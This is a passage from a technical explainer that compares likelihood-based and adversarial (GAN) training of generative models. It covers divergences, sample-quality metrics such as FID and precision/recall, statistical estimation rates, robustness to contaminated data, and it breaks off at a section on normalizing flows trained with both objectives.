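# Do Adversarial Objectives Recover True Distributions Better Than Likelihood Training?

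## The two ways of training and how closeness to a distribution is measured

A generative model is a computer program that produces new examples resembling those in a dataset, such as photographs, sentences, recordings or protein sequences. Researchers usually treat the dataset as a finite sample from an unknown probability distribution, called the true distribution. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters, in practice the weights of a neural network, until the model's distribution is close to the true one.

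Engineers mostly train these models in one of two ways. In likelihood training, they adjust the model so that it gives the real data high probability. In adversarial training, they add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the model's samples from real data, and adjust the model so that the discriminator fails. A model trained this way is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

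GANs were introduced in 2014. According to *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025), they became popular because their images looked more realistic than those of the likelihood-trained models of the time, although training was unstable and the generator could end up producing only a narrow range of images. Large language models start from likelihood training, and the diffusion models that later displaced GANs in much of image generation use a closely related objective. Whether an adversarial objective gets closer to the true distribution is still unresolved, partly because people mean different things by "closer".

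### Three meanings of recovery

Suppose a dataset of pet photographs comes from a true distribution in which 70% of pictures show dogs, 29% cats and 1% ferrets. We could require a model to give every possible picture its correct probability. We could instead require only that each picture it produces look like a real photograph, or only that it sometimes produce every kind of picture, including ferrets. A model that draws only flawless dogs produces realistic samples but omits 30% of the data. If it drew flawless dogs, cats and ferrets in equal numbers, it would cover all three animals but still have the wrong probabilities.

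A model with exactly correct probabilities also has the other two properties, but one with approximately correct probabilities may not, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed with two constructions in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. A lookup table that stores the training images and replays them produces perfect samples but assigns very low probability to any image it has not stored. The opposite failure occurs when an excellent model is mixed with white noise, so that 99% of samples are noise and 1% come from the good model. The mixture gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so the log-probability of an image falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For a 32-by-32-pixel image, log-probabilities can differ by thousands of nats between models, so the mixture would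 score almost as well as the good model while producing noise nearly every time.

The argument shows that we can't infer good samples from a good likelihood, or a good likelihood from good samples, without further evidence. It doesn't show that real models behave like this mixture, which nobody trains on purpose.

Computing probabilities and drawing samples can also differ in computational difficulty. Tewari describes a result by Kearns and colleagues on a class of simple logical circuits. A learner can efficiently find a program that samples from the circuit's distribution, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program can compute the probabilities. Naor later constructed a case where the probabilities are easy to compute but sampling is hard. GANs learn to sample, producing images without computing how probable each one is.

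### Likelihood training

Write p_data for the true distribution and p_model for the model's. With n training examples, likelihood training maximises the average log-probability

(1/n) Σᵢ log p_model(xᵢ).

As n grows, this average approaches E_data[log p_model(x)], where E_data means the average over examples drawn from the true distribution. The forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL, measures the mismatch between the two distributions:

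KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = E_data[log p_data(x)] − E_data[log p_model(x)].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so the parameters that maximise the second average also minimise the divergence. Maximum likelihood and minimum forward KL are therefore the same problem. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Goodfellow (2017) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that exact minimisation therefore recovers the true distribution whenever the model family contains it. In practice the true distribution is unknown, so engineers minimise the divergence from the empirical distribution, which puts all its weight on the n training points. A flexible enough model can minimise this divergence by memorising those points, which is why researchers report likelihood on held-out data.

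The constant first term is minus the entropy of the true distribution, which nobody knows for photographs or English prose. So held-out likelihood can rank two models by forward KL, but it can't measure how far the better one is from the true distribution.

The families of likelihood-trained models differ in how they get hold of p_model(x).

Autoregressive models, which include nearly all large language models, split an example into a sequence of elements and write its probability exactly as a product of conditional probabilities: p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}). A network outputs a probability for every possible next element given the previous ones, and the training loss is the average of −log p over the elements that actually came next. Normalizing flows also give an exact likelihood, by passing simple noise through an invertible network and tracking how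 much the network stretches or squeezes volume.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) give up exactness. A VAE draws a hidden vector z from a simple distribution and turns it into an example through a decoder network, so the probability of x is an integral over every z that might have produced it, and nobody can compute that integral for a deep network. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution e(z | x) over plausible hidden vectors. Training then maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

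log p_model(x) ≥ E_e[log p_model(x | z)] − KL(e(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from the encoder's proposal to the true distribution of z given x, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Diffusion models also start from a lower bound on the likelihood, but most train on a modified version of it. A fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise to a training image in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo the steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and trained the network to predict the noise ε in a noisy image. The bound then becomes a weighted sum of squared errors ‖ε − ε_predicted‖², with one term per noise level. They found that dropping the weights gave better images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, it cut the FID (a distance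 between real and generated images, lower being better) from 13.51 to 3.17. The bound on the code length for test images, a measure of likelihood, got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension.

The usual explanation is that the unweighted loss puts less emphasis on nearly clean images, where the remaining errors are too fine to notice. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (Shi and Titsias, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on a series of hypothetical models in which the true denoising step replaces the learned one at low noise levels. The paper proves that each such replacement gives, on average, a better bound, and that reweighted losses are weighted sums of these improved bounds plus a constant. This gives the popular losses a stronger justification as likelihood training, but the individual bounds need non-negative weights, so the overall weighting must not decrease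 as the noise level rises. The improved bounds also belong to models that nobody can sample from, because the true denoising steps are unknown.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a game between two networks. The generator G turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator D takes an example x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks act on the same quantity,

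V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_model[log(1 − D(x))],

which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down.

Hold the generator fixed and ask what the best possible discriminator would be. At any single point x, the contribution to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_model(x) log(1 − D(x)). An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) has its maximum at y = a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator is

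D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)).

If an image is three times as common in the data as among the generator's samples, the discriminator's best output is 0.75. An optimal discriminator therefore estimates the ratio between the two densities, and it outputs 0.5 everywhere once they match.

Now put D\* back into V. Let m be the equal mixture (p_data + p_model)/2. Each denominator equals 2m, so each term becomes a KL divergence to m minus log 2:

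V(D\*, G) = KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_model ‖ m) − log 4 = 2 · JSD(p_data, p_model) − log 4.

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL terms. It is zero only when the distributions agree and never exceeds log 2. The game therefore has its lowest value, −log 4, exactly when the generator reproduces the true distribution. In theory, this guarantee is as strong as the one for maximum likelihood.

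The guarantee assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step. They also recommended training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), where z is input noise, because the original loss gives almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects all generated samples. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that the practical procedure is commonly interpreted as an empirical version of minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Theis and colleagues warned that the function GANs optimise in practice can be very different from that divergence.

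If the discriminator is imperfect, training the generator may not reduce the divergence. For any D, V(D, G) is at most 2 · JSD − log 4, so the generator is minimising a lower bound on the divergence, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out. The divergence may stay large while this bound falls. A VAE, by contrast, raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which guarantees a minimum level for the likelihood itself. Goodfellow notes that the generator gets all its information about the training data through the discriminator. Training therefore does not correct differences from the real data that the discriminator has not learned to detect.

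Later versions of the GAN used other divergences. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon are all f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio. Because the discriminator estimates that ratio, adversarial training can target any of them. GANs trained to minimise forward KL still made sharp pictures and covered few kinds of image, so Goodfellow concluded that the choice of divergence probably explains neither result.

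Wasserstein GANs use a measure outside this family, the least total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, classes it as a geometric discrepancy. The discriminator, usually called the critic, outputs an unbounded score f(x) and is trained to maximise E_data[f(x)] − E_model[f(x)] under a limit on how steeply f may change. When two distributions don't overlap, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 however far apart they are, but the Wasserstein distance shrinks as they get closer, which gives the generator a direction to move in.

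### Two peaks and one Gaussian

A small calculation shows how the objectives differ. Suppose half the data comes from N(−4, 1), a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean −4 and variance 1, and half from N(4, 1). Suppose also that the model is a single Gaussian. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters lets it represent the true distribution.

For a single Gaussian, maximum likelihood matches the mean and variance of the data. The mean is 0 and the variance is 17, which is the variance of each peak (1) plus its squared distance from the centre (4² = 16). The entropy of the data is about 2.11 nats and the average of −log p_model under N(0, 17) is about 2.84, so the forward KL is 0.72. If the model is instead centred on the right-hand peak, as N(4, 1), half the data lies about 8 units from its mean, where its density is close to zero. The average of −log p_model rises to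 17.42 and the forward KL to 15.3.

Reverse KL, KL(p_model ‖ p_data), swaps the two distributions and averages over the model's samples. Samples from N(4, 1) land where the true density is half the model's, so the reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The missing left-hand peak adds almost nothing to this because almost no samples fall there. The broad Gaussian has a higher reverse KL, about 2.10 nats.

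| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, N(0, 17) | 0.72 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| One peak, N(4, 1) | 15.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Neither model gets the probabilities right, and which is closer to the true distribution depends on whether one wants to cover all the data or produce only realistic samples. The broad Gaussian covers all the data, but about 37% of its samples fall within two units of zero, where only 2.3% of the data lies. The one-peak model produces only realistic samples but misses half the distribution.

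The last column shows that the two candidates have nearly the same Jensen-Shannon divergence, which matters because people often describe GANs as if they minimised reverse KL. In a similar toy problem, Theis and colleagues found that the Gaussian with the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence did settle on one peak, so the behaviour seems to depend on the case. More importantly, Jensen-Shannon divergence increases very little when a model omits something rare. In the pet photograph example, a model that never draws a ferret but is otherwise perfect has an infinite forward KL, a reverse KL of 0.01 nats, and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.0035 nats.

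The three divergences disagree here only because the model is a single Gaussian. If it were a mixture of two Gaussians, each divergence would reach zero at the true distribution. Theis and colleagues state the general rule that most training procedures give the same answer if the model family contains the true distribution and data is unlimited. Objectives give different answers when the model is misspecified, when data is limited, or when optimisation stops before reaching the best parameters. All three problems plausibly affect models of real photographs, and theory can't establish which matters most. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* that forward KL makes a model with limited capacity spread its probability too thinly, and that this is why likelihood-trained image generators rely so heavily on guidance, an adjustment at sampling time towards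 more typical images.

### Measuring closeness from samples

GANs provide no likelihood, so comparing the two kinds of training on images means comparing samples. Almost all the standard measures pass real and generated images through a network already trained to classify photographs, then compare the resulting lists of numbers, called features, instead of the pixels.

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. The procedure takes features from the last pooling layer of a classifier called Inception-v3 and computes their mean m_r and covariance matrix C_r over the real training images. It does the same for 50,000 generated images, giving m_g and C_g. Treating both sets of features as if they were Gaussian, it computes

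FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. The reference set matters: the FID of 3.17 that Ho and colleagues reported is relative to the training images, as is customary, and relative to test images it was 5.24.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. In the two-peak example, the broad Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data, so it scores a perfect 0 even though more than a third of its samples fall in the near-empty gap. The one-peak model scores 25.8. Features of real photographs are not this simple, but the FID still depends only on their means and covariances, so it doesn't measure any other difference between the distributions.

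A single number also can't separate realism from variety. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compared two configurations of StyleGAN, a GAN for faces, with nearly equal FID. One made good pictures with modest variety. In the other, almost every picture was visibly broken. They proposed two separate scores. Around each real image, in feature space, draw a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. The union of these balls stands for the region where real data lies. Build a second region in the same way from the generated images. Then

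precision = the share of generated images that fall inside the real region,

recall = the share of real images that fall inside the generated region.

They took features from another classifier, VGG-16, and used k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind.

An isolated image has a large ball, however, and large balls make for generous scores. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, designed two replacements that use only the balls around real images, N of them, with M generated images:

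density = (1/kM) × the sum, over generated images, of the number of real balls that contain each one,

coverage = (1/N) × the number of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

Density weights generated samples more heavily where real images are densely packed, and it can exceed 1. If the two distributions are identical, expected density is exactly 1, and expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2^k in large samples, or 0.969 at the k = 5 that Naeem and colleagues recommend.

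A one-dimensional example shows how the four scores can differ. Suppose the real points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the generated points are at −6, 8, 9, 11 and 12, and k = 2. The distances from each real point to its second-nearest real neighbour are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 8, so the real "balls" are the intervals from −2 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 1 to 5, and 2 to 18. Four generated points fall only in the last interval, and −6 falls in none. The generated point at −6 is 15 units from its second-nearest generated neighbour, so its interval runs from −21 to 9 and contains four of the real points. The fifth, at 10, lies inside the interval around the generated point at 9.

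| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 of 5 generated points lie in a real interval | 0.8 |
| Recall | 5 of 5 real points lie in a generated interval | 1.0 |
| Density | 4 containments, divided by k × 5 = 10 | 0.4 |
| Coverage | 1 of 5 real intervals contains a generated point | 0.2 |

The generated set has no points among the four clustered points that make up most of the data, yet a single bad sample gives it perfect recall. Coverage reflects the omission by falling below 0.83, the average for identical distributions at this sample size. With thousands of images, one bad sample would distort recall less, but in the same way.

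### Target and proxy

The target is the true distribution, but everything computed during training or evaluation is a proxy for it, and a model can improve on the proxy without getting closer to the target. The broad Gaussian with an FID of zero is one example. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives another, a generator that outputs only the two training images that are farthest apart. Both images are real, so precision is 1. The ball around each one extends to the other and contains practically every other image, so recall is very likely 1 too.

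Even without estimation error, precision and recall compare only which examples are possible under each distribution, not how probable they are. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, point out that both can therefore reach 1 for entirely different distributions, if the same examples are possible under each. For example, a model of pet pictures could score 1 on both while drawing ferrets 98% of the time, as long as it could still draw the full variety of dogs and cats. Density and coverage also have flaws. In the tests of *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), density was badly biased at 10,000 samples or fewer, and coverage stayed at 1 while the diversity of the generated data changed.

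Held-out likelihood is the best-justified proxy because it differs from forward KL only by a constant. But Ho and colleagues found that most of their diffusion models' code length described image details that viewers couldn't perceive, so a better likelihood may reflect improvements that don't matter to people using the images.

The problem is more serious in adversarial training because the proxy is part of the training itself. The generator is trained to do better against the current discriminator, and researchers then often judge the result by FID, which depends on the features of another classifier. When an adversarially trained model scores better, it may have moved closer to the true distribution, or only closer in the respects that the discriminator or the metric can detect. These two cases are hard to tell apart for photographs, because nobody can write down their distribution, but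 researchers can calculate the error on simpler data whose distribution is known.

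## Three estimation problems where the answer can be proved

If we know the form of the true distribution except for a few numbers, such as its centre, we can calculate how far each training objective's estimate falls from the right answer. Theorists have done this for several problems and found that the better objective depends on the problem. In the first problem below, the data come from a correctly specified model; in the second, from a thin surface in a large space; and in the third, from a source that mixes in some errors.

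### A correct model and plenty of data

Take a family of distributions p_θ with one unknown parameter θ, and suppose the data really come from the member with θ = θ₀. The score of an example x is the slope of log p_θ(x) as θ varies, measured at θ₀. Its average over the true distribution is zero. Statisticians call its variance, I, the Fisher information, and I also equals the average downward curvature of log p_θ(x) at θ₀. Near θ₀ the log-likelihood of n examples is therefore close to a parabola, with a slope equal to the sum of the n scores and a curvature of about nI. The peak of a parabola lies at a distance of slope divided by curvature, so

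θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ (1/I) × (average score over the n examples),

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. The average of n scores has variance I/n, which gives the estimate a variance of about 1/(nI). By a classical result, the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance. Maximum likelihood reaches the bound as n grows, and this is what it means to call it asymptotically efficient.

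An adversarial estimator can match it under stricter conditions, which Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, worked out for economic models. Economists can often simulate such a model without being able to compute its likelihood. The method draws m synthetic observations from p_θ, trains a discriminator to tell them from the n real ones, and searches for the θ at which the trained discriminator does worst. If the model is correct and the discriminator rich enough, then

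θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ (1/I) × (average score over the real data − average score over the synthetic data).

The variance is now (1 + n/m)/(nI). The n/m term comes from the randomness of the synthetic sample and is negligible when m is much larger than n.

Kaji and colleagues checked the formula by estimating the centre of a logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Here I = 1/3, so the standard error multiplied by √n should be √3 (1.73) for maximum likelihood and √6 (2.45) for the adversarial estimator with n = m. Simulations with 300 real and 300 synthetic observations came close to both figures. With 3,000 synthetic observations, the formula gives 1.82 for the adversarial estimator, and the simulated value was 2.00.

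The proof is incomplete for neural discriminators. A discriminator can be somewhat wrong as long as its error hardly changes with θ, because the estimate depends only on the shape of the loss around its minimum. Kaji and colleagues prove that the error behaves this way for logistic-regression discriminators but have to assume it for large neural networks, and they advise users to plot the loss and inspect it. A network with three hidden units did well in the logistic example, with a standard error of 2.52. A discriminator that is too simple loses information. In the extreme case where it can only output 1/2, the loss is flat and θ can't be identified from the data.

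So the adversarial estimator can do no better than maximum likelihood here, and Kaji and colleagues don't recommend it where the likelihood is available. It has practical advantages in other settings. The usual simulation method in economics matches chosen averages, such as the mean and the mean square, between simulated and real data. With eleven such averages and 200 observations, its standard error was eight times that of maximum likelihood, compared with three times for an adversarial estimator given the same inputs. In a model of workers choosing between two sectors, some parameter values made an observed choice impossible. The log-likelihood at those values is minus infinity, so a search routine can't use it to find better ones, while the adversarial loss stays finite.

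If the model is misspecified, the two methods generally converge to different answers even with unlimited data, but the difference can be tiny. When Kaji and colleagues fitted a slightly wrong model of yes-or-no choices, the two limits were 1.740 and 1.744.

These results concern where the estimates end up. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, compared the individual training steps, starting from a method called noise-contrastive estimation. In that method the discriminator contains the model. Its output is D = p_model/(p_model + q), where q is a fixed noise distribution, and training improves D's classification of real data against noise by adjusting p_model. Goodfellow asked what happens if q is a frozen copy of the current model, renewed after every step. The gradient of the value function V with respect to the model's parameters is

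∇V = E_data[∇log p_model − ∇log(p_model + q)] − E_q[∇log(p_model + q)].

At the moment of copying, q equals p_model but doesn't change with the parameters, so ∇log(p_model + q) is half of ∇log p_model. The first expectation becomes ½ E_data[∇log p_model]. The second is half the average of ∇log p_model over the model's own samples, which is zero because probabilities add up to one. This leaves half the likelihood gradient. Maximum likelihood can therefore be carried out, step by step, by training the model to tell real data from generated data.

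The result doesn't carry over to a GAN, where the model is the generator. Let r(x) = p_data(x)/p_model(x). To follow the likelihood gradient, the generator would have to reduce the average of −r(x) over its samples, with r held fixed. In the GAN game with an optimal discriminator, it reduces the average of −log(1 + r(x)) instead. For a kind of picture that the generator makes a thousand times too rarely, the first quantity is −1,000 and the second is about −6.9, so the GAN game gives much less weight to such pictures. Goodfellow notes that the discriminator contains the information needed to follow the likelihood gradient. But an untrained generator almost never produces a sample with a large r, so the estimated gradient is extremely noisy.

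A GAN can be as efficient as maximum likelihood, even though it can't follow the likelihood gradient, because a generator that is already nearly right receives about half that gradient. When r is close to 1, −log(1 + r) is approximately −log 2 − (r − 1)/2, whose slope is half that of −r. The objectives behave differently when the generator is far from the true distribution or can't represent it.

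### A distribution on a thin surface

A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost all such lists look like static. Many theorists therefore assume that realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. A distribution confined to such a surface is singular, meaning it has no density in the full space, so the likelihood calculation above fails.

The smallest example is data on a line in a plane, where the first coordinate follows N(0, 1) and the second is always 0. Suppose two Gaussian models both have standard deviation 1 along the line. Model A has the right centre and a standard deviation of 0.01 across the line. Model B's centre is 3 units too far along the line, but its standard deviation across the line is only 0.0001. Relative to A, the wrong centre lowers B's average log-likelihood by 4.5 nats, while being a hundred times thinner raises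 it by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. B therefore has the higher likelihood, although its samples are centred in the wrong place. A thin enough model could outweigh any error along the line in the same way.

Forward KL is infinite for both models, so it can't correct this ranking. All the data lies on the line, and any distribution with a density in the plane assigns probability zero to the line. Held-out likelihood normally differs from forward KL by a constant, but here that constant is infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for both models. The Wasserstein distance does separate them, because it is about 0.008 for A and 3 for B.

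Adding noise to the data fixes this problem with likelihood. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to both coordinates of every data point. The noisy data has a density, and a model can no longer raise its likelihood by becoming thinner than the noise. Model A's width of 0.01 would now incur an average penalty of 50 nats for points too far from the line. The best width is 0.1, and at that width a model with the wrong centre scores the full 4.5 nats worse. However, the model learns a blurred version of the data, so the blur has to be removed afterwards.

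Chae (2022), in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions*, asked how much this detour increases the estimation error. He assumed that each data point is g(Z) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₀, where Z is random input and g is an unknown smooth function. The target is the distribution of g(Z) without the noise. The difficulty depends on the smoothness β of g, roughly how many derivatives it has, and on its intrinsic dimension t, but not on the number of pixels. Chae and three co-authors had earlier proved that maximum likelihood on n deliberately noised data points has an expected Wasserstein error of order n^(−β/(2(β+t))) + σ₀, up to logarithmic factors. For a GAN-type estimator he proved n^(−β/(2β+t)) + σ₀, whose first term falls faster as n grows.

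That comparison has two weaknesses. The likelihood figure is only an upper bound, so the likelihood method may do better than anyone has proved, although Chae thinks this unlikely. The discriminators in his proof are not neural networks, and nobody could compute the estimator in practice. He adds that likelihood methods would be preferable when σ₀ is large, because the data is then no longer close to a thin surface.

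*Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard, 2023) improved the rate for noiseless data and removed much of the second weakness. In Chae's notation, the Wasserstein error is of order n^(−β/(2β+t−2)), again up to logarithms, or n^(−1/2) where that is slower. Chae had conjectured that this rate was the best possible, and it is minimax optimal, so no method can have a faster one for the hardest distribution in the class. For a general smooth g, the proof still relies on discriminators that nobody can compute. With computable neural networks, it needs the stronger assumption that the data have a smooth density on a smooth surface without corners or self-intersections.

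Diffusion models already include the noise repair, because they learn the data at many noise levels at once. In *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) proved that when the data have a density of smoothness s that fills a d-dimensional cube, these models reach a Wasserstein error of order n^(−(s+1−δ)/(2s+d)) for any fixed δ > 0. This is the best possible rate except for δ. It is also practically the same as the rate for Wasserstein GANs, since a density of smoothness s corresponds roughly to a function g of smoothness s + 1.

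The table compares the results for a function g with smoothness 2 and four intrinsic dimensions, ignoring σ₀, δ and logarithmic factors. The last column gives each rate at a million examples. The theorems don't specify constants, so these values show only how fast the errors shrink.

| Method | Where the data lies | Wasserstein rate | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on noised data (Chae and co-authors) | Near a thin surface | n^(−1/6) | 0.10 |
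| GAN-type estimator (Chae) | Near a thin surface | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Wasserstein GAN (Stéphanovitch and colleagues) | On a thin surface | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Diffusion model (Oko and colleagues) | Throughout a four-dimensional cube | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes about 64 times as much data at the first rate and 8 times as much at the last.

Chae offered his result as a partial explanation of why GANs outperformed likelihood methods on real data. The diffusion result weakens that explanation, because diffusion models belong to the likelihood family and have no discriminator. The table may show an advantage of GANs over one way of using noise rather than over likelihood training in general. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because Oko and colleagues assume a density that stays above a positive minimum everywhere in the cube and is very smooth near the edges. They extend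 the theory to thin sets only when these are flat planes, whereas the GAN theorem covers curved surfaces.

Their proof also departs from ordinary training. A diffusion network learns the gradient of the noisy data's log-density, which can grow without limit as the noise goes to zero. Oko and colleagues therefore stop sampling slightly early. To get the best Wasserstein rate, they also train a separate network for each range of noise levels. Errors at low noise are larger but matter less for this distance, because samples barely move late in sampling. They suggest that ordinary training may achieve something similar implicitly, but they don't prove it.

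These theorems all describe networks that exactly or nearly minimise their training objective, and gradient training may not find such networks. Chae cites experiments by Stanczuk and colleagues in which Wasserstein GANs, trained as they are in practice, did not approximate the Wasserstein distance. He argues that this failure could be an advantage. If the critic could be any function that meets the steepness limit, a flexible generator would reproduce the training sample. The Wasserstein distance from that sample to the true distribution can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/D), where D is the dimension of the full space, which is hardly at all when D is 3,072. His faster rate requires a much smaller set of discriminators, about as complex as the generator.

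### Contaminated data

So far every data point came from the distribution we want to estimate. Now suppose 90% of the data comes from N(0, 1) and the other 10% always equals 10, perhaps because a sensor sometimes fails. We fit a single Gaussian N(η, 1) and want η to be 0, the mean of the uncontaminated distribution.

The maximum likelihood estimate of η is the mean of the data, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The alternative is to minimise the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

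| Centre η | Average −log-likelihood (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.37 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5.87 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 46.37 | 1.00 |

The log-likelihood of a Gaussian depends on squared distances, so a few remote points can move the estimate a long way. If the bad points were at 100, the likelihood estimate would be 10, but the total variation estimate would still be 0. A model centred on 0 misses the bad 10% of the data, which adds 0.10 to the total variation distance however far away those points are.

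The estimate can't be far off even if an adversary chooses the bad points. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* uses the triangle inequality to show this, and allows the adversary to delete data as well as add it.

The argument in that 2019 paper bounds the error in this example. The uncontaminated distribution is within 0.1 of the data, and the best-fitting Gaussian is at least as close to the data, so the two distributions are at most 0.2 apart. For Gaussians with variance 1, this means their centres are within about 0.51 of each other.

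This recipe doesn't work directly on a finite sample, because the total variation distance between a list of points and any Gaussian is 1. The discriminator has to be restricted, as it was for thin surfaces. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, studied which restrictions work. A fraction ε of their data comes from an arbitrary distribution, and the rest from a Gaussian in p dimensions with an unknown centre. The best achievable squared error in estimating that centre from n points is of the order of p/n or ε², whichever is larger. Tukey's median achieves this error, but its computing time grows exponentially with p. Gao and colleagues proved that two kinds of GAN also achieve it if p/n and ε are small enough. One uses total variation with a logistic-regression discriminator. The other is the original Jensen-Shannon GAN, with at least one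 hidden layer in the discriminator and a limit on its output weights.

Robustness depends on the discriminator's hidden layer as well as on the adversarial objective. Without a hidden layer, the discriminator in a Jensen-Shannon GAN can detect only a difference in means, so the generator only has to match the sample mean. In the example above, that GAN would return 1.0, the same as maximum likelihood. Gao and colleagues simulated this with 80% of the data from N(1, 1) and 20% from N(t, 1). Without a hidden layer, the estimate followed the overall mean, 0.8 + 0.2t, however large t became. With one, the estimate rose at first and then returned to 1 as t increased further.

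It also depends on the divergence. *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (2021) reports that other researchers proved a Wasserstein GAN is not optimal for this problem.

Training can fail even where the theorem holds. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, with 80% centred at 0 and the other 20%, the contamination, centred at 5 in every coordinate. On average, the Jensen-Shannon GAN's estimate was 0.059 from the true centre, and the total variation GAN's was 10.57. The plain sample mean would be off by about 10, so the total variation GAN did slightly worse than a method with no protection against contamination, despite its optimality proof. The proof assumes the best possible discriminator, but gradient steps left the discriminator at a local optimum, where it repeatedly moved the generator towards the contamination.

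The Jensen-Shannon GAN did not win every comparison either. With 5% contamination centred only 0.5 away in each coordinate, its error was 0.139, against 0.053 for iterative filtering, a method from theoretical computer science that was given the contamination rate.

Whether robustness is desirable depends on whether the minority points are errors or real examples. If the points at 10 are sensor failures, 0 is the right estimate, not 1.0. If they are real, like the ferrets among the pet photographs, the model centred on 0 misses a tenth of the true distribution. The total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases, and nothing in the data distinguishes errors from rare real examples. Maximum likelihood doesn't recover the minority either. It centres the single Gaussian on 1.0, which fits the majority worse and still produces almost no points near 10.

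The robust estimate also assumes that the uncontaminated data forms a single Gaussian. A generator that could produce a second peak would reduce the total variation distance to zero by reproducing the erroneous points at 10 as well. An ideal GAN with a flexible generator would therefore not filter out errors or drop modes. Image GANs have flexible generators, so when they omit some kinds of real images, the more likely causes are a discriminator that fails to detect the omission and training that doesn't reach the optimum.

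## One network trained both ways, 2017

Comparing a GAN with a likelihood-trained model usually involves two different networks, only one of which has a likelihood. In 2017 two research groups used a normalizing flow as the generator, which let them train the same network with either objective and score it on held-out likelihood as well as on its samples.

Because a flow is invertible, each image x = G(z) comes from exactly one noise vector z. If f is the inverse of G, the density of an image is

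log p_model(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, with z = f(x).

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. Where the generator shrinks a small region of noise to a hundredth of its volume, the images are a hundred times as dense as the noise was. Both groups used the flow described in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016), whose layers make the determinant quick to compute. Likelihood training uses this formula, whereas adversarial training does not use it and passes samples G(z) to a critic. The main restriction is that z must contain as many numbers as the image, whereas GANs normally use far fewer.

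Stored images have whole-number pixel values, so a density model could raise its likelihood without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on those values. To prevent this, both groups added uniform noise one grey level wide to every pixel. For colour images they reported the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits per colour value of each pixel. Lower is better, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values scores 8.

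### Flow-GAN

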